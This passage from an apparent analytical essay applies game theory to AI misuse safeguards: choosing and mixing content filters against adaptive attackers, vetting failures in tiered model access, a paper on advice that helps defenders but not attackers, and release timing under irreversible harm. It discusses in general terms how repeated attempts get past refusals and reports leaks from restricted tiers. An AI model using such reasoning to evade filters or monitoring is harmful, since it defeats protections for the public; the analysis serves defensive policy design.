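|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected rate, q above 0.4 | A | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Highest expected rate, q below 0.4 | B | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Maximin or minimax regret, single filters | C | 55 | 55 | 35 |
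| Maximin, mixtures allowed | 50% A, 50% B | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Minimax regret, mixtures allowed | 60% A, 40% B | 66 | 56 | 24 |

The regret mixture does 4 points worse than the guarantee against Y and 6 points better against X. It puts more weight on A because the wrong choice loses more points when the adversary uses X.

Regret is less sensitive than maximin to an attack that every filter mostly fails to block. In an earlier section's example, A blocks 10 per cent of such an attack, B 12 and C 8. Under maximin, the company would then choose B alone because it blocks 2 points more than A. The regrets against that attack are at most 4 points, so under the regret rule the company would still choose C if it must use a single filter, and the same 60/40 mixture if it can mix them. This makes sense if the company's only possible response to the attack is to choose among these filters.

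However, adding a useless option can change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose a vendor offers filter D, which blocks 98 per cent of X and none of Y. D's own largest regret is 80, so the company won't buy it. But D raises the best available result against X, so the largest regrets of A, B and C become 40, 68 and 43. A now has the smallest of these, so it replaces C as the choice. A company that uses minimax regret to choose a release policy should therefore compare only policies it could really adopt.

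A mixture's average outcome is also less informative for releases than for filters. A company can choose a filter at random for each of a million requests, but it can publish a model's weights only once. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to publish or withhold them, it gets one of the two outcomes rather than their average. The single-policy rows of the table are therefore a better guide to a release decision.

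### Weak adversaries

Many adversaries choose their attacks badly. The even mixture of A and B blocks 60 per cent of attacks whether an adversary uses X or Y, so a poor choice between them does not raise the block rate. An equilibrium policy does better only if an adversary makes a worse mistake, such as using an attack that the filters block more than 60 per cent of the time.

*Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a forum post by a hobbyist who wrote programs for the game, describes the same problem. A program that plays at random breaks even against both the best and the worst opponents. A program that looks for patterns in its opponent's moves beats weak players, but an opponent who knows the method can plant a false pattern and then exploit the response. One compromise is to pick a random move from the opponent's whole history and play whatever beats it. This gains a little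 from an opponent who favours one move and is close to random play if the opponent has no favourite.

A company can make a similar compromise with the filters. Suppose it expects 80 per cent of attacks to use X. If it sends a share p of requests to A, it blocks 40 + 40p per cent of attacks when the forecast is right, and at least 80 − 40p per cent whatever the mix of attacks.

| Share sent to A | Blocked if the forecast is right | Guarantee |
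|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 70% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 40% |

Each extra point the company hopes to gain lowers its guarantee by a point. It can decide on the lowest guarantee it will accept, say 50 per cent, and use the forecast to gain as much as it can without going below that.

A company can go back to the even mixture of filters if attackers change their methods, but it may not be able to reverse a release decision. If it publishes a model's weights after seeing only clumsy misuse, it cannot withdraw them when a more capable group arrives, and a patient group has a reason to stay quiet until the weights are published. The forecast may also be wrong from the start if it relies on banned accounts, which leave out attackers the company never caught.

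### When vetting fails

Under tiered access, attackers can either attack the safeguards on the public version or pose as someone who qualifies for the restricted one. If they choose the easier route, strengthening the other does not help. A company that tightens its public filters every month but gives contractors restricted access after a weak check may gain very little protection.

A restricted tier does make it easier to filter the public version more strictly. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that its filters block out of caution. A wider margin stops more attacks but turns away more honest users, a drawback that an earlier section included in the payoffs. If honest specialists can do their work through the vetted tier, the company can accept a wider margin for everyone else.

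But the vetted tier can include many more people than the number of companies suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a security executive, David Lindner, who thinks thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the 40 companies and that a leak was nearly inevitable. The outsiders who gained access reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

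A larger failure involved people whom Anthropic paid to give feedback on its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon filters did not run on this traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, though these figures do not show how many people misused that access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote in its risk report that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors".

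Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it or passing it on, independently of the others. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent. With 50,000 people, it is 99.3 per cent. A tier for a few dozen testers is therefore a very different policy from a tier for every verified professional, even if the company checks each person equally carefully.

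Vetting also changes which types of adversary remain. Suppose building a convincing false identity lowers an impostor's payoff by 20, and one impostor in ten gets through. Applying is then worthwhile only for an impostor who would gain more than 200 from access. An opportunist who would gain 10 stays away, but a well-resourced group that would gain 1,000 applies. The impostors inside the tier are therefore few but unusually dangerous, so the company needs to keep monitoring vetted users for well-resourced impostors.

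Access tiers control who may log in, but they do not protect against theft of the model weights, which are the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic includes security against weight theft among its protections, and OpenAI lists encrypting saved model versions among its measures for Astra.

### Can a model help only defenders?

Vetting would matter less if a model could give advice that helps defenders but not attackers. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can do this without knowing who the user is. Their example is a chatbot that refuses to suggest ways of upsetting a coworker but describes similar tactics to someone who claims to be the victim.

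In their main model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game once. Both know the payoff table, but it may be too large for them to solve. An AI with no such limit gives advice. They prove that three properties cannot all hold:

1. Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the defender learns enough to compute her maximin strategy.
2. Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to compute his own optimal strategy.
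3. No situational awareness: both players can read the same advice and have everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and every problem the defender can solve. It applies to almost all games, excluding those with certain kinds of ties.

The proof works because finding an optimal strategy from scratch is hard, while deriving the attacker's from the defender's is comparatively easy. Suppose the advice for the filter game is to use A and B half the time each. The attacker sees that only A and B matter and checks that X and Y do equally well against this mixture. He then solves a single linear equation for the share of X that makes A and B equally good, which is 0.4, as before. In a table with thousands of rows, the advice would save him most of the computation.

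Any two of the properties can hold together, as long as the attacker can't solve every game unaided. The AI can advise only the defender, advise everyone or say nothing. These options correspond roughly to tiered access with perfect vetting, public release and withholding. Mattsson and colleagues present vetting users as a way around the theorem, and cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted releases as examples.

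The result is narrower than its title suggests. Maximal helpfulness requires an exact solution to every game, so the theorem doesn't show how much a company could reduce harm by making the advice slightly worse. The theorem also measures harm by what the attacker can compute. A defender who follows her maximin strategy still gets at least the value of the game, however much the attacker knows. She loses only what she would have gained from his mistakes. People who never asked for the advice are more likely to suffer, and the model leaves them out. Finally, the result concerns advice only if attackers could not have found their strategy without it, which depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about which problems are computationally hard.

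In Mattsson and colleagues' second model, the AI provides information instead of computing power, by telling players a fact they don't know. In one game, two players search for a treasure hidden in one of two places. Without advice, each expects to get half of it. If only the defender learns where it is, she expects three quarters, but if both learn, each expects half, as before.

Another game has four equally likely situations. In two of them the truth is useful only to the defender, and in the other two only to the attacker. If the AI always reveals the truth, the defender's expected payoff stays at 1/2. If it reveals only the first two situations and sends one uninformative message in the other two, her payoff rises to 3/4. So a model that cannot identify its users may still do some good by choosing which topics it helps with. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 resemble this approach. The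 model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but its filters block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which more often help attackers. The approach works only to the extent that the topic separates defenders from attackers.

When payoffs are not opposite, an AI that tries to help defenders can make them worse off. In the paper's example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. An AI that can prove a defender is strong will do so, because the proof deters the attack and raises that defender's payoff to 3. But the attacker then infers that any defender without proof is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves weak defenders with −10. The average payoff for defenders falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to reveal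 nothing, so the ability to commit is valuable here too.

### Rare and irreversible harm

If one successful attack could cause a disaster, the payoff should be the probability that no attempt succeeds while the policy is in force, rather than the average block rate.

The maximin mixture blocks 60 per cent of attempts against X and the regret mixture blocks 66 per cent, but this difference hardly matters when attempts can be repeated. With ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time under the maximin mixture and 98.4 per cent under the regret mixture. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts, a company needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of blocking each one.

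By the same arithmetic, at least one of ten requests would get past Astra's refusals about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 99.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true figures could be quite different, because OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring behind the model's own refusals, and real attempts are not independent. An answer to one forbidden request is also usually far from a disaster. But a refusal rate above 90 per cent is not enough on its own when attackers can keep trying.

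An average also counts all successes equally, even though some are much more serious than others. Anthropic's proposed scale for techniques that get past cyber safeguards has levels from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each is five times more serious, one technique at level 4 counts as much as 125 at level 1. A policy that stops 99 per cent of techniques but misses the only one at level 4 could therefore be much worse than a policy that stops 80 per cent, including that one.

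Irreversibility also affects when to release. Suppose public release is worth 10 per half-year, tiered access is worth 4, and public release has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a disaster in the first half-year. Six months of tiered access would reveal the danger safely. After a disaster or a warning, the company uses tiered access for the second half-year.

| Policy for the year | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
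|---|---|---|
| Public release at once | 17.9 | −0.1 |
| Tiered access first, then public if safe | 13.9 | 13.9 |

If the damage is limited, the company does better to release the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Hosted models allow this, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 with new safeguards after an export control directive. If the damage is large and permanent, withdrawing the model afterwards helps little, and waiting is better even though the disaster is just as unlikely. The example assumes that the tiered period carries no risk, which the Mythos Preview leak makes doubtful. If tiered access had a 1 per cent chance of causing the larger disaster, waiting would be worth only about 4 instead of 13.9, and much of its value would depend on keeping the first group of users small.
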